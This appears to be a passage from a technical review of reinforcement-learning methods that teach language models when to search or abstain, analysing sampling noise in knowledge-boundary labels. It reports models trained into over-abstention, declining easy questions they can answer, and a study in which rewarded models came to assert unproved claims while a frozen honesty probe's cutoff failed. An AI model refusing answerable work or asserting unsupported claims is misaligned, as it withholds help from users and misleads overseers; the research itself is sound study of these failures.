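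The targets from memory are not quite on-policy. The model writes them in response to a prompt that doesn't mention a search engine, and the formula doesn't specify which prompt precedes them in training. The most direct way to teach the model to skip a search would be to place the targets after the prompt that offers the search engine. Each target would then be sampled from the same weights but under different instructions.

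### How the categories moved

Chen and colleagues compared the share of questions in each category at the start of training (steps 1 to 40) and near the end (steps 201 to 240), using Qwen2.5-7B and questions that require several facts. Both-wrong fell by 5.8 percentage points, Efficiency rose by 4.2 points, and Hallucination fell. They conclude that the model was learning to answer more questions from memory.

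The movement was probably smaller than 4.2 points. Questions the model can answer from memory include both Efficiency and Hallucination, so the fall in Hallucination offsets part of the rise in Efficiency. Because the four changes must add up to zero and Efficiency rose the most, the share of questions answerable from memory rose by between 1.6 and 4.2 points. The rest of the fall in Both-wrong came from questions that the model learned to answer by searching. Each period covers 2,560 questions, at 64 per step, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of a little over one point between two periods.

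AKBE causes part of the shift it measures, because every Efficiency and Hallucination target trains the model to answer without searching. Chen and colleagues could separate that effect from ordinary learning by running plain GRPO and using the same eight rollouts without search only for measurement, but they don't report such a run. Tang and colleagues found a larger change in one training run. The share of questions answerable without search rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300, but they don't make clear which model or reward the run used.

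### The offline control

Chen and colleagues built Offline AKBE to test whether the labels need to stay current. It uses the same four categories and target rules, but a single fixed model generates all the labels and targets. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the key and the average number of searches per question. Multi-hop questions require several facts, and single-hop questions usually require one.

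| Model and method | Multi-hop correct (%) | Multi-hop searches | Single-hop correct (%) | Single-hop searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 45.40 | 3.16 | 54.97 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, Offline AKBE | 45.84 | 2.45 | 55.06 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, AKBE | 46.82 | 2.60 | 55.90 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO | 43.19 | 3.77 | 53.96 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Offline AKBE | 44.22 | 2.68 | 54.08 | 1.01 |
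| Qwen2.5-7B, AKBE | 45.24 | 2.94 | 54.59 | 1.00 |

On multi-hop questions, both models scored about one point higher with current labels than with frozen ones. Frozen labels still improved on plain GRPO, by about a third of AKBE's gain for Qwen3-4B and half for Qwen2.5-7B.

The fixed model in this control was a checkpoint that had already been through GRPO training, not the starting model. Its labels therefore overstate what the policy knows early in training, and train it to answer from memory when it still needs to search. Chen and colleagues give this explanation, and the lower number of multi-hop searches supports it, although Offline AKBE searched slightly more than AKBE on single-hop questions. Labels from an untrained model, such as those R-Tuning uses, would usually err in the other direction and train the model to look up facts it had since learned. The control provides little evidence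 of how much harm that would do.

It also changes two things at once, because the fixed checkpoint supplies both the labels and the target rollouts, so the policy learns from text that another model wrote. A cleaner control would take the labels from the fixed checkpoint and the target rollouts from the current policy whenever it had produced a suitable one.

A gap of one point is also small for this kind of experiment. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, and they chose which checkpoint to report by its score on the test sets. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can change substantially with the seed, system prompt or conversation template. AKBE did beat the offline version in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven test sets and two models. But chance variation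 in one training run can affect a model's scores on all seven test sets, so this is much weaker evidence than 14 separate training runs would be.

The reported averages also depend on how the test sets are weighted. For AKBE on Qwen3-4B, the paper prints a multi-hop average of 46.82, but the plain mean of the four scores is 44.10. The printed figure fits a mean weighted by the number of questions, which favours the largest set, 2WikiMultihopQA. Plain means would widen AKBE's lead over the offline version to about 1.5 points for both models, largely because Bamboogle would count for a quarter of the average. Bamboogle has 125 questions, and AKBE's lead on it is three questions. The paper's headline gain of 1.85 points over GRPO is a plain mean over all seven sets, and more than a third of it comes from six extra correct answers on Bamboogle.

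### Labels from the untrained model

Tang and colleagues ran the test that Chen and colleagues left out. For each question, their method, SAAS, samples four rollouts with search and four without. If at least two of the rollouts without search are correct, SAAS treats searching as unnecessary and deducts 0.05 from the reward for each search. If no rollout without search is correct but at least one with search is, it deducts only for searches beyond the fewest that any correct rollout used. It deducts nothing on other questions. The deductions apply only to fully correct answers and begin only after validation accuracy stops improving.

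Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 45.8 per cent of test questions correctly when trained with labels from the current policy, but 42.8 per cent when the labels came from the untrained model and stayed fixed throughout training. This is direct evidence that outdated labels reduce accuracy, and the 3-point gap is three times the one in AKBE's control.

However, the model with frozen labels searched slightly less, 1.07 times per question instead of 1.13. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation, because the labels came from the untrained model, which could presumably answer fewer questions from memory. They should therefore have penalised fewer searches. The trained model may have forgotten some answers and then been penalised for looking them up, but Tang and colleagues don't test this.

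SAAS is also sensitive to the threshold for correct answers. When Tang and colleagues kept the labels current but required one, three or four correct answers instead of two, accuracy fell to between 43.0 and 43.7 per cent. That is almost as large a drop as frozen labels caused. With only one figure per variant, chance could account for part of either loss.

Unlike AKBE, SAAS doesn't improve on the accuracy of plain GRPO. Across three models, it cut searches by 43 to 67 per cent and lost 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. The timing of the penalty made a large difference, as it did for KARL and BAPO. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy dropped to 40.9 per cent.

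### Which parts of AKBE help

Chen and colleagues removed the categories of target one at a time, using Qwen3-4B on multi-hop questions.

| Targets used | Correct (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 45.40 | 3.16 |
| All three | 46.86 | 2.60 |
| Without Tool-dependent | 43.56 | 2.15 |
| Without Efficiency | 46.50 | 2.92 |
| Without Hallucination | 46.55 | 2.58 |
| Tool-dependent only | 46.02 | 2.85 |

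The Tool-dependent targets are essential because without them, every remaining target is an answer from memory, and the model stops making searches it needs. Used alone, they produce over half of the reduction in searches by teaching the model to find an answer with fewer queries. The Efficiency targets mainly reduce the number of searches, and the Hallucination targets barely affect it. Removing either of these two sets changes accuracy by about a third of a point, which is too small to interpret from single runs.

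The weight λ has to stay small. AKBE was more accurate than GRPO at values from 0.05 to 0.2, but its accuracy fell sharply above that. This experiment supports a small λ better than Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument for a value near 1/16, the reciprocal of the number of rollouts with search. Their calculation for balancing the two terms first gives λ as roughly 1 divided by the share of questions with a target, or about 1.3. They then replace this with 1/16 by arguing that a single target shouldn't outweigh 16 rollouts.

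Chen and colleagues also tried a version with DPO, a method that raises the probability of a preferred rollout and lowers that of a rejected one. The rejected rollouts were wrong or had the most searches. This version overtook GRPO between steps 80 and 140, then collapsed after step 150. They suggest that the preferred and rejected rollouts were so similar that the model learned to avoid tool calls in general. The term that plain AKBE adds to GRPO only raises the probability of its targets, and training with it was stable.

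AKBE improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms as well, but by only 0.36 to 0.55 points on multi-hop questions, compared with 1.4 for GRPO.

Even with the eight extra rollouts, a training step with AKBE took 15 per cent less time on average than a GRPO step, because rollouts without search don't wait for a search engine and the others became shorter. AKBE made 8.4 per cent fewer searches during training, and its responses were 23 per cent shorter. The extra rollouts slow training early on, before the model has learned to search less.

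### Putting the cost of a call in the reward

A simpler approach is to pay less for correct answers that use more calls. Wang and colleagues do this in OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), which multiplies the correctness reward by a factor for efficiency. Let m be the number of calls in a rollout and n the fewest calls in any correct rollout for that question so far. In the GRPO version, with c set to the maximum number of calls, the factor simplifies to

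- cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n = 0
- sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is above 0

A correct rollout with exactly n calls earns the full reward of 1, and an incorrect rollout earns 0 regardless of how many calls it makes. If a model once answers the treaty question without searching, n becomes 0. With a limit of four calls, a correct answer then earns 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two.

This is a form of tracking, but n can only fall. One lucky guess sets it to 0 for the rest of training, even if the model can't repeat the answer or later forgets it. GRPO's scaling also magnifies small penalties. If all eight rollouts are correct and only one didn't search, that rollout gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.87, but its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

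In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy mostly held up. With PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's searches on Natural Questions fell from 3.3 to 1.0 per question, while its accuracy barely changed, at 44.6 per cent instead of 44.9. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 40.3 to 35.5 per cent with PPO but improved with GRPO.

Other groups report larger losses. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, OTC-PO reduced Qwen3-4B's multi-hop accuracy from 45.40 to 41.27 per cent but barely changed its single-hop accuracy, which is consistent with the penalty mainly suppressing the later searches in a chain. *AdaTIR* (2026) also reports losses in mathematics with a code tool, and notes that the official code for OTC-PO isn't public. Ye and colleagues had to write their own version. Their 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.01 tool calls per rollout after step 300, although their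 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not collapse.

SAAS and *Beacon* (2026), a method for answering questions about images, both use the reward to distinguish necessary calls from needless ones, which Chen and colleagues argue a reward can't do for each question. Their argument does hold for a flat penalty, which in Tang and colleagues' experiment reduced accuracy and led to a collapse around step 250. *Beacon* gives a correct answer that used code a smaller reward if another rollout in the group succeeded without code, and the full reward if none did. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) combines rollouts without tools with penalties that depend on difficulty, and reports 18 to 25 per cent fewer calls than GRPO and better accuracy.

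### A budget that doesn't move

Ye and colleagues reject the idea of tracking the policy at all. They argue that the number of calls a task needs is a property of the task, and that a target taken from the policy's own rollouts can tighten until the model makes no calls. Before training, a judge model reduces a successful attempt at each task to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes a fixed budget. The cost of a rollout is

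u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − share of the required evidence found)

The reward falls as u rises. An extra call uses a third of the budget on a task with a budget of three calls, but only a tenth on a task with a budget of ten. To prevent collapse, the method also adds the original successful attempt to every group.

On GAIA, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 51.3 to 57.4 per cent while its tool calls fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per task. Ye and colleagues' version of OTC-PO, tested at a checkpoint before the collapse, scored 52.1 per cent with 5.6 calls. The methods also differ in how they handle evidence and in the added attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed budget. On four multi-hop question sets, the 9-billion-parameter model was less accurate after training than before.

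Their argument suits their training tasks, whose original solutions all took at least five calls. It suits the treaty question less well, because the number of searches needed drops from one to zero once the model learns the answer. With a budget of one, a model that answers correctly from memory makes no calls but finds none of the evidence, so u is 1. If it instead uses its one search to find the right page and answers correctly, u is also 1. The reward is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor answering from memory.

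### When the search results are poor

AKBE checks whether searching led to a correct answer but not whether the retrieved passages were good. Feng and colleagues' KbPO assesses both the model's certainty, using the stability measure from the first section, and the quality of what it retrieves. Together, these assessments sort questions into four quadrants, and the reward depends on the quadrant. In one quadrant, memory and retrieval both fail. AKBE has no target for such questions, but Feng and colleagues identify them as a source of hallucination and include them in the reward.

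KbPO also generates its own training questions, developing them over repeated rounds to probe the boundary. On ten test sets, it outperformed strong baselines and hallucinated less. These tests compared complete methods, so they don't separate the benefit of knowing the boundary from the benefit of the choice of questions. KbPO's labels can also become outdated as training changes the model, because it measures certainty with the model's weights frozen.

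## How accurate is a boundary estimated from a few samples?

Methods that track the boundary during training use only a few rollouts to label each question. SAAS uses four without search, KARL and AKBE use eight, and REIN uses sixteen. These labels can be wrong, because a model that answers a question correctly one time in ten may fail eight times in a row, and a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it correctly once.

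### What a run of failures shows

As the first section showed, K independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. For a question with p = 0.1 and eight rollouts, this is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, so the at-least-one rule would label the question unknown in that share of groups and known in the other 57 per cent. Two successive groups would give different labels 49 per cent of the time, even if the policy hadn't changed.

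The same formula shows how much a trainer can conclude from K failures. By the usual convention, a value of p remains credible if it would produce K failures at least 5 per cent of the time. The largest such value satisfies (1 − p)^K = 0.05, which gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| | 4 rollouts | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no success if p = 0.02 | 92% | 85% | 72% | 52% | 27% |
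| Chance of no success if p = 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance of no success if p = 0.3 | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% upper bound on p after no success | 53% | 31% | 17% | 9% | 5% |

Huang and colleagues give the same bounds for 8 to 64 rollouts. Eight failures can't rule out a p of 0.3, the value for the treaty question. The bound is roughly 3/K, so it falls slowly. It takes 59 rollouts to get it below 5 per cent and 299 to get it below 1 per cent.

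The bound applies to a single question. The share of mistakes among questions labelled unknown also depends on the mix of questions in the training set. Suppose 1,000 questions include 300 with p = 0, 200 with p = 0.1 and 500 with p = 0.6. With eight rollouts per question, about 386 would be labelled unknown, but the model could sometimes answer 86 of those, or 22 per cent. With sixteen rollouts, about 337 would be labelled unknown, and the model could sometimes answer 37 of those, or 11 per cent.

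### Lucky guesses

More rollouts increase the opposite error of mistaking lucky guesses for knowledge. Under the at-least-one rule, a model that guesses at random passes most four-option questions with eight rollouts and 99 per cent with sixteen.

A trainer could instead require five correct answers out of eight. Random guessing among four options would then pass only 2.7 per cent of the time. But a model with a 0.6 probability of answering correctly would fail 41 per cent of the time, so the stricter rule produces fewer false "known" labels and more false "unknown" ones.

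Under the at-least-one rule, adding rollouts also lowers the boundary. A question has an even chance of passing at a p of 0.16 with four rollouts, 0.08 with eight, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.01 with 64. A trainer can keep the cutoff fixed, at 0.3 for example, by comparing it with the share of correct rollouts. Extra rollouts then reduce both kinds of error. The standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/K), which for p = 0.3 is 0.16 with eight rollouts and 0.06 with 64.

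### How REIN uses its sixteen rollouts

In REIN, the model first reasons towards a draft answer. It then writes a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and finally gives an answer or says "I don't know". The total reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

- a correct final answer, with weight 8
- the required format, with weight 3
- a non-empty reflection, with weight 1.5
- a reflection that judges the draft correctly, with weight 2
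- the boundary term, with weight 4

The boundary term is +1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an abstention, it is −1 if any of the sixteen final answers is correct and +1 if none is. If the accuracy term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the total reward, leaving out format and reflection, is 12 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and either −4 or +4 for an abstention. A single lucky guess among the sixteen therefore changes the reward for abstaining from +4 to −4.

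Huang and colleagues used a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the format, then applied GRPO to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The prompt mentioned "I don't know" as an option in the first phase of GRPO but not in the second. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems not used in training. "No answer" includes abstentions and a few unusable outputs.

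| Share of questions (%) | GSM8K correct | GSM8K no answer | GSM8K wrong | MATH correct | MATH no answer | MATH wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruct model | 83.4 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt that invites abstention | 78.9 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 38.7 | 28.5 | 32.8 |
| Fixed three-way reward (TruthRL) | 80.6 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 48.7 | 15.0 | 36.3 |
| REIN without the boundary term | 85.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 51.2 | 0.0 | 48.8 |
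| REIN | 85.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 50.9 | 16.5 | 32.6 |

The boundary term removed many wrong answers and almost no correct ones. On MATH, the model declined 16.5 per cent of the questions and lost only 0.3 points of correct answers. The loss was larger where guesses are more likely to be right. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen declined 6.5 per cent of the questions and lost 1.2 points.

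The reflections mainly improved the model's judgement of its own drafts. On GSM8K, the model's reflections endorsed 28 per cent of wrong drafts when GRPO was used without reflection training or the boundary term. Reflection training reduced this to 19 per cent, the boundary term to 20 per cent, and the two together to 11 per cent. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 84.8 to 90.6 per cent, and the boundary term alone produced nearly all of that gain.

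Across all four test sets, Qwen produced 2,454 correct drafts and 747 wrong ones. It withheld an answer after 33 of the correct drafts and 210 of the wrong ones, and it corrected another 82 wrong drafts. Most of its abstentions therefore replaced errors, but it still gave wrong answers after the other 455 wrong drafts.

The paper reports identical scores for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on all four test sets, to the decimal place, for both accuracy and endorsement of wrong drafts. Two different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error. The Qwen results don't depend on either set.

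### Four, eight or sixteen rollouts

Huang et al. and Gao et al. both varied the group size, but their results differ. The REIN rows below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with shares calculated from the reported coverage and accuracy. The KARL rows are for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

| Method and test set | Rollouts | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Boundary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
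| REIN, GSM8K | 4 | 83.6 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 78.4 |
| REIN, GSM8K | 8 | 84.2 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 84.2 |
| REIN, GSM8K | 16 | 85.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 89.7 |
| REIN, MATH | 4 | 48.3 | 14.6 | 37.1 | 72.1 |
| REIN, MATH | 8 | 49.6 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 79.5 |
| REIN, MATH | 16 | 50.8 | 17.3 | 31.9 | 85.3 |
| KARL, Natural Questions | 4 | 32.2 | 56.8 | 12.0 | – |
| KARL, Natural Questions | 8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | – |
| KARL, Natural Questions | 16 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 16.0 | – |

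(The printed figures for KARL with four rollouts add up to 101 per cent.)

Huang and colleagues don't define boundary accuracy or name the standard they measured it against. Elsewhere, they call a question "truly beyond" the boundary if 64 samples contain no correct answer, so boundary accuracy may mean agreement with that test. If so, it would rise with the group size almost automatically, because a larger group is closer to the full 64 samples.

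The GSM8K figures do not fit this reading well. A label from four rollouts would disagree with the 64-sample test almost only when all four failed and one of the 64 succeeded. An accuracy of 78.4 per cent would therefore mean that roughly a fifth of the questions produced four failures in a row. Yet the model trained with four rollouts failed on only 16.4 per cent of the test questions when given one attempt, and four failures in a row should be rarer than one. Huang and colleagues may have measured the labels on other questions or earlier in training. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 could also have made failures more common than in the final test, which always took the most probable token. The increase in accuracy from four to sixteen rollouts is plausible, but the exact percentages are hard to interpret.

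The 64-sample test can also be wrong. A question with p = 0.02 gets no correct answer in 64 samples 27 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues used the test to check the trained model's abstentions. Depending on the test set, 78 to 83 per cent of the questions that the model declined were beyond the boundary, and the model declined 66 to 73 per cent of the questions beyond it. For StrategyQA, these figures imply that about 10 per cent of the questions were beyond the boundary. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would practically never be wrong 64 times in a row. On those questions, the model must have been consistently wrong or have kept declining. Huang and colleagues don't specify which policy produced the 64 samples. They also describe a comparison of group sizes from 1 to 64 but don't give the results.

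KARL has no measure of boundary accuracy, but its results changed much more with group size. With four rollouts, the model abstained on 56.8 per cent of questions. Gao and colleagues attribute this to false "unknown" labels, which led the model to abstain on questions it could have answered. The formula supports this explanation. At p = 0.3, the model has a 24 per cent chance of failing all four rollouts, but only a 6 per cent chance of failing all eight. Going from eight to sixteen rollouts did not improve the results. The extra rollouts mostly relabel questions with p around 0.1 or below, which the model would usually get wrong anyway.

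REIN's results don't fit this explanation, because its models abstained less with four rollouts than with sixteen. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce an abstention only if the group contains one. If a model abstains 2 per cent of the time, a group of four rollouts contains an abstention 8 per cent of the time, and a group of sixteen 28 per cent. When abstentions are rare, as in REIN, having fewer groups that contain one could outweigh the effect of the false labels.

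Neither experiment isolates the effect of label accuracy, because a larger group also gives the model more rollouts to learn from and a steadier average for calculating advantages. A cleaner test would always train on sixteen rollouts but take the label from four or eight of them chosen at random, or from all sixteen, so any difference in abstention would come from the labels.

### Pooling samples over time

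A trainer can also get more samples per question by keeping the results of earlier visits to it. This steadies the estimate, but the older results come from an older policy. A running average lets the trainer choose how quickly to forget them:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × share correct in the new group

With a weight a of 1, the average uses only the newest group, and with a smaller weight it depends more on earlier groups. The table shows the treaty question over six visits of eight rollouts each, with a weight of 0.3 and a starting average of 0.10. The true p jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 between the second and third visits.

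| Visit | True p | Correct out of 8 | At-least-one label | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Beyond | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | Within | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5 | Within | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 6 | Within | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5 | Within | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6 | Within | 0.56 |

Over the first two visits, the at-least-one label flips although the policy hasn't changed, while the average stays near 0.1. After the jump, the newest group shows the improvement immediately, but the average doesn't pass 0.5 until the fourth visit with the new p. A trainer using 0.5 as the cutoff would assign three outdated "unknown" labels in the meantime. With 10,000 training questions and batches of 64, a question comes up about every 156 steps, so three visits could cover several hundred updates.

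When p is steady, the running average has a standard error √(a/(2 − a)) times that of a single group. For a = 0.3 this factor is 0.42, so the average is about as precise as a fresh sample of 45 rollouts. When p rises by d per visit, the average eventually lags behind it by d(1 − a)/a, which is 2.3d for a = 0.3. With p near 0.3, the standard error is about 0.07, and a rise of 0.03 per visit also produces a lag of 0.07. If p changes faster, a larger weight on the newest group would probably be better.

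KARL can't use this kind of average because it goes through its training questions only once, so it never gets a second group of samples for the same question. Its labelling errors can still cancel out across similar questions.

### Predicting the success rate

Another group of methods estimates p to select training questions that the model gets right only some of the time, since the others give GRPO no signal. Dynamic sampling generates rollouts for more questions than it needs and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. Its estimates reflect the current model but take a lot of compute. The filter would also discard the all-wrong groups that abstention training needs.

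*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of those rollouts with a prediction. Its method, MoPPS, keeps a probability distribution over each question's current success rate and updates it whenever training produces new results for that question. To choose the next batch, MoPPS draws a possible success rate from each distribution and selects questions based on the draws. A question with few past results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets chosen even if its average looks unpromising. The new rollouts then make its estimate more precise.

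On Countdown, a number puzzle, MoPPS performed about as well as dynamic sampling with 21 per cent of the rollouts. Its predictions also had a strong rank correlation with measured success rates, so they put the questions in roughly the right order. That is enough for choosing questions of medium difficulty, but not for labelling questions as answerable or not. If every prediction were 0.2 too low, the order would be perfect, but many answerable questions would fall below the cutoff.

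An estimate for one question can also draw on results for others. *DARE* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the current policy to generate rollouts for a small reference set of questions at every step. A small network then predicts success on the remaining questions from their similarity to the reference set. This avoids using old data, but assumes that similar questions have similar success rates. That assumption is reasonable for algebra problems that require the same steps, but weaker for isolated facts, since a model may know about the Treaty of Turkmenchay and not the Treaty of Gulistan.

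The policy has no past results at the start of training, so *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses another model's success rates as starting estimates and updates them with results from the policy. This more than halved the number of early groups with uniform rewards. With DAPO, a training method that includes dynamic sampling, it used 10.6 per cent fewer rollouts at the same average accuracy on a mathematics test.

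The starting estimates are Beta distributions, which work like a tally of imaginary successes and failures. Suppose the other model answers the treaty question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the trainer counts this as four successes and one failure. If the current policy then fails all eight attempts, the estimate is 4/13, or 0.31. Starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would give 1/10. Borrowed estimates are useful for choosing early questions, but a heavily weighted one could hide that the current policy doesn't know the answer.

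### Reading the model's internal state

Sampling could become unnecessary if the model's internal state showed whether it was about to answer correctly. REIN is somewhat encouraging, because its written reflections predicted correctness about as well as agreement among sixteen samples. Huang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reflection scored 0.857 on GSM8K and 0.786 on MATH, while agreement scored 0.849 and 0.792. Combining the two raised the scores to 0.884 and 0.818.

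A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the model's internal state more directly by taking the network's activations as input. A trainer fits it on labelled examples and can then apply it to a new question without generating an answer. But reinforcement learning changes the network, so a probe fitted beforehand could become outdated, just as a fixed label can.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on logic problems. A 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded unproved claims that it did, and in some runs the model came to say so almost every time. They fitted a linear probe before training and applied it unchanged to ten of these collapsed models. The probe still separated problems where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92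 to 0.99.

However, training had shifted the scores, so the probe's original cutoff no longer worked. With that cutoff, the probe classified 55 to 98 per cent of the problems with no valid proof as provable. In models that stayed honest, the same probe and cutoff were 91 to 99.6 per cent accurate. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a trainer who monitored only AUROC would miss this failure.

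Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint. Their prompts listed pairs of words, and the probe had to identify the partner of a given word from the model's internal state. As GRPO trained the model to write code, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. They caution that the comparison can't distinguish a change in how the network stores information from a loss of that information.

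Both probes tested for something the prompt already determined, either a logical conclusion or a word pair. A probe for the knowledge boundary would have to detect whether the model can recall a fact that isn't in the prompt. The closest evidence is a 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues, as summarised by Bottman and Oblomkov. After supervised fine-tuning had damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", probes fitted on the original model could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a frozen probe would detect that the model had learned about the Treaty of Gulistan during training.

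A trainer could check whether the cutoff has shifted by comparing the probe's scores with the fresh success rates that GRPO already produces for every question in the batch. This would take little extra computation, and the same success rates could be used to reset the cutoff or refit the probe. The probe could then combine evidence from many questions under the current policy, which would reduce the noise from using only eight rollouts per question without relying on old samples.

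## Can tracking reinforce the model's own mistakes?

Sampling noise makes some labels wrong, marking known answers as unknown or unknown answers as known. Abstention biases the labels toward unknown, because a reply of "I don't know" gives no evidence of what the model would otherwise have answered. A trainer who counts only the correct answers in a group can therefore label a question unknown when the model could have answered it, and then reward the model for abstaining.

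### The feedback loop

As an earlier example showed, abstaining can make further abstention more likely. To measure the effect, let u be the probability that the model abstains on a question, and let p be the probability that it is right when it does answer. A single rollout is then correct with probability p(1 − u), so a group of eight contains no correct answer with probability

(1 − p(1 − u))^8

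For the treaty question, where p = 0.3, this rises from 6 per cent if the model never abstains to 27 per cent if it abstains half the time and 78 per cent if it abstains nine times in ten, even though the model knows the same amount in each case.

The same reasoning shows how accurate the model must be for answering to pay. Under KARL's reward, a rollout that answers earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, which averages 2p − 1. A rollout that abstains earns +1 if none of the other G − 1 rollouts is correct, and −1 if any of them is. Answering therefore has the higher average reward only when

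p > (1 − p(1 − u))^(G−1)

This is a rough, unpublished calculation based on the expected raw reward. It ignores GRPO's normalisation, which measures each reward against the rest of the group. The fourth column below, which accounts for normalisation, gives the value of p at which the advantages of all the attempts in a group sum to zero on average, so that the update favours neither answering nor abstaining.

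| Replies that abstain | Groups of eight with no correct answer (p = 0.3) | Break-even p, raw reward | Break-even p, GRPO advantages | Average reward (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 6% | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.63 | 0.43 | +0.51 |
| Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Close to 1 | 0.50 | Close to +1 |

Both versions of the break-even point rise with abstention, but the raw-reward version rises too far because it leaves out how a correct answer affects the rest of its group. A correct answer changes the label for the whole group, which cuts the reward for every abstention in it from +1 to −1. GRPO compares rewards within the group, so this change favours the correct answer.

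The last column also shows that a model abstaining on every question earns +1 on every rollout, the same reward as for answering them all correctly. The training log could therefore be even more misleading than under the fixed three-way reward, where abstaining on everything earns 0.

### Two stable outcomes

With an ordinary answer key, the reward for a given reply stays the same throughout training. KARL's reward for "I don't know" depends on the other replies in the group, so it changes as the policy changes. As a result, training on the same question can lead to two different outcomes, depending on the starting policy.

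For the treaty question, the pressures to answer and to abstain balance when the model abstains about 64 per cent of the time, calculated from GRPO's advantages, or 47 per cent, calculated from raw reward. Training pushes the model towards always answering if it abstains less often than that, and towards never answering if it abstains more often. By the GRPO calculation, any question with p between about 0.22 and 0.5 has these two stable outcomes. From any starting point, training leads to abstention when p is lower and to answering when p is higher, as long as the model still attempts an answer occasionally.

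This analysis treats each question separately and keeps p constant. In practice, learning would widen the gap. While the model is answering, GRPO can reinforce "Gulistan" and raise p from 0.3 to 0.7, but once the model stops answering, GRPO has no correct replies to reinforce. The model also uses the same weights for every question, so training on hard questions can push it past the tipping point on easier ones.

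In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how much the starting model can matter. They trained search agents from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from a version they had first fine-tuned on 5,000 search examples written by a stronger model. The figures are averages over three sets of multi-hop questions.

| Training condition | Original: correct (%) | Original: refused (%) | Fine-tuned: correct (%) | Fine-tuned: refused (%) |
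|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 49.3 | 1.7 | 55.2 | 1.2 |
| Reward of 0.2 for refusing | 0.0 | 92.1 | 48.8 | 23.9 |
| 30% unanswerable training questions | 30.5 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 1.8 |

When a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, a reward of only 0.05 for refusing made the original model refuse 99.9 per cent of the questions. These rewards were fixed, so the outcome can depend on the starting point even without tracking. The two starting models also differed in ability, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how often each one refused at first.

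### Silence on questions the model can answer

A trainer can find out whether a model that declines to answer can still answer correctly by forcing it to respond. Che and colleagues did this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which they trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. Of the training questions, 80 per cent were ones the model answered correctly 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent were ones it answered correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. They then tested it on 500 other questions of the easier kind.

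Within ten updates, the median probability that the model would attempt an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a control, Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore made the model decline easy questions that it could usually answer correctly.

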